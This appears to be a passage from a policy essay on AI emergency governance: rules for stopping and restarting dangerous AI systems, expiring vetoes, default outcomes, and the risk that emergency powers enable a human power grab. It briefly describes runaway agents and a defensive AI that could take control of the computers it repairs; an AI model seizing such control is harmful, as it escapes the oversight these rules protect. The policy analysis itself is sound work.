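One remedy is to let a single person stop a system but require several to restart it. This suits the runaway agents, where an hour's delay could be disastrous and a needless stop would do relatively little harm. But if each of five people raises a false alarm every two years, there will be 2.5 needless stops a year. If each stop takes 60 days of negotiation to reverse, the system will be off for about 150 days a year.

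A time limit would help. If a stop ended after three days unless three of the five confirmed it, the same false alarms would cause only seven or eight days of stoppage a year. The rules would also have to prevent one person from ordering a new stop every three days on the same grounds. Each stop should apply to only one system, so that someone worried about a chatbot could not also shut down the software protecting the power stations.

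Requiring less than a unanimous vote would be a sensible way to approve restarts and defences, but a council of two cannot do this, because either one government's approval is enough or both must agree. A council of seven could require five votes, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept a rule that let others outvote them on their own security. Such rules are more promising within a company or a country, where courts can make the losing side comply.

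Vetoes could also expire. The treaty instead makes the Director-General's emergency measure lapse after 30 days, so a government that opposes it need only wait. If vetoes lapsed, that government would have to find support for keeping the measure out of force. The time limit would have to suit the danger, though. A ten-day veto might do little harm in a dispute over inspection rules, but would be far too long during an attack on the power supply.

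Another possibility is to let a few people override a veto and have someone else review their decision afterwards. Two officials might approve the defence of the power stations, and an independent panel could examine that approval within 72 hours. This works only if the panel can undo what the officials did. It could order the power companies to disconnect a program, but not recall a model already released to the public. The override should therefore cover only reversible actions and end automatically if the panel fails to meet.

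All these rules need a default for when nobody agrees, and no single default is safe in every case. The suggestions below cover the three emergencies.

| Matter | Default if nobody agrees | Main risk of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable system | It does not start | A country that ignores the rule gains ground |
| A system that is behaving dangerously | It stops | People lose a service they depend on |
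| A tested defence already in use | It keeps running | A hidden fault goes on doing damage |
| An untested defence during an attack | Limited use for a short time | It makes the attack worse |
| Inspection after a credible accusation | It goes ahead | Governments use accusations to spy |

International law already has an example of the last rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so an accused government cannot block the visit alone. But no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

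Defaults also affect bargaining. If a leading company's system stays off until everyone agrees, its competitors have a reason to delay, whereas the company has a reason to delay if the system stays on. Agreeing on the defaults in advance would at least make them harder to exploit, because nobody would yet know whose system would be at fault.

### Whether emergency powers invite a takeover

Most of these remedies let someone act before others have consented, which is what a would-be dictator wants. A president could announce that AI had become dangerous and order every company to switch off its systems, while keeping the army's running. This would give him the exclusive access to AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. Russia similarly misused the Polish confederations to get the partitions ratified.

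Barnett and Scher reply that a halt is less likely to serve a dictator if many countries design and enforce it together and accept the same rules than if one country imposes it after winning the race. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the monitoring in their treaty, but consider the present course far more dangerous. They argue that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

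The comparison is less clear in Barnett and Scher's own ratings, which put the risk of a lasting bad regime at "mid" both for the off switch and halt and for continuing today's light regulation. They rate the risk "high" only for a race led by the US government. But they do not expect light regulation to last, and if it led to such a race, the halt would look safer.

Another reply is that the power to switch AI systems off is usually less useful to a dictator than the power to direct them, because someone who can only switch them off cannot order them to arrest his opponents. This reply holds only if he must switch off his own systems too. An emergency law could require that, give the decision to restart to other people, and let courts and the legislature keep the AI tools they need to check what he is doing. A president whose troops obeyed him could still ignore the law.

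Defending the power stations is harder because officials would need emergency power to act. A system able to repair thousands of computers might also be able to take control of them. Governments could reduce this danger by testing defensive systems beforehand and giving several independent bodies access to them, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for AI in general. In an emergency, officials could then use a limited set of tools quickly, but would need wider consent for anything else. If an attack required something nobody had tested, they would have to choose between a slow decision and trusting a few people with a dangerous system.
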